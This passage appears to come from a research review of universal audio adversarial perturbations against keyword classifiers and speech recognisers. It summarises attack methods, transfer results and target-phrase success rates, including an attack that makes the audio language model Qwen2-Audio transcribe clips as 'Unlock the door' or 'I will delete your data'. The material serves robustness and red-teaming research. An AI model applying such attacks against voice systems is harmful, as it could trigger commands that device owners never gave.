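*Enabling Fast and Universal Audio Adversarial Attack Using Generative Model* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2020) trains a neural network to produce the perturbations, and reports only overall rates for speech commands. On a convolutional network with ten classes, its perturbations had a fooling rate of 90.0%, compared with 52.8% for UAP-HC, which is further evidence that UAP-HC is a fairly weak attack. Its perturbations still had a rate of 73.5% when they were made on a different network.

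An overall rate of 90% can hide large differences between words. With ten equally common classes, it could mean that every word has a rate of 90%, or that nine have a rate of 100% and one has a rate of 0%. A targeted perturbation might well produce the second pattern by leaving its own target word unaffected, as the imitations did on Model A.

Xie and colleagues also plotted their perturbations for five target words. For each target, the universal perturbations fell among the individual ones, even though the universal ones did not depend on any particular recording. This fits the idea that a universal perturbation contains features of one class. However, the same generator made both kinds, which could explain some of the similarity.

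*AudioFool* (Fakih, Kanj and colleagues, 2023) tested transfer between more varied keyword networks. Its attack optimised the strength of each frequency in a repeating sound instead of every sample of the waveform. The resulting universal perturbations transferred between convolutional networks and recurrent ones, which process sound as a sequence, but this does not tell us whether the same words are most vulnerable in each.

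### Larger speech systems

Research on larger systems has mostly moved from keyword labels to whole sentences, so "source class" often has no clear equivalent. *CommanderUAP* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) attacked Kaldi, a widely used speech-recognition toolkit, by first making a perturbation that hides the original words, then adding a second that produces a chosen command. Across ten commands, the success rate on 100 test recordings averaged 64.6%, ranging from 55% for "read mail" to 84% for "take a picture". These differences are between target commands, and the recordings were of read sentences rather than single keywords.

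The perturbations made in these two stages transferred poorly to other systems, which Sun and colleagues attribute to overfitting to Kaldi. They also describe an experiment by Lu and colleagues (2021) on three types of transcription network, in which universal perturbations succeeded more than 99% of the time on one type but almost never on another. If architecture can change the overall success rate that much, results for small convolutional networks may not reliably predict which words are vulnerable in newer systems.

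A more recent paper, *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (Ziv, Lapid and Sipper, 2025), describes an attack on Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts sound as input. The researchers made each perturbation using recordings of read sentences, so that the model would transcribe other recordings as a chosen phrase. They then tested it on 1,000 clips from each of three datasets, including Speech Commands. Random noise with the same amplitude limit never succeeded.

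| Target phrase | Speech Commands clips | Read sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Hey Qwen | 61.0% | 79.4% |
| Unlock the door | 85.5% | 94.5% |
| I will delete your data | 93.6% | 89.0% |

The easiest phrase to produce depends on the recordings. "Unlock the door" has the highest rate for read sentences, and "I will delete your data" has the highest for single words. So a ranking of targets may not hold for a different kind of speech, even on the same network. Ziv and colleagues do not break the results down by the word in the original clip, although the dataset's labels would make this easy.

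Their perturbations could also be much larger than those for Model A. The limit for each sample was 0.02, so a one-second perturbation at that limit throughout would have an L2 norm of about 2.5, or 25 times Model A's cap of 0.1. *DUAP* likewise reports that universal attacks on speech recognition need much larger perturbations than attacks on speaker recognition. It also finds that attacks aimed at a particular output transfer better to commercial systems than attacks meant only to cause errors. This fits with how well the perturbations that seem to imitate "left" transferred, but it does not directly test whether imitation is the reason.

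None of these 2025 and 2026 studies reports fooling rates by source keyword. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* doesn't either, because speech denoisers have no keyword labels. There appear to be no published class-by-class tests of universal perturbations on transformer-based keyword classifiers or on keyword classifiers trained to resist attacks, though some may exist. It is unknown whether "no" and "go" are still unusually vulnerable on such networks.
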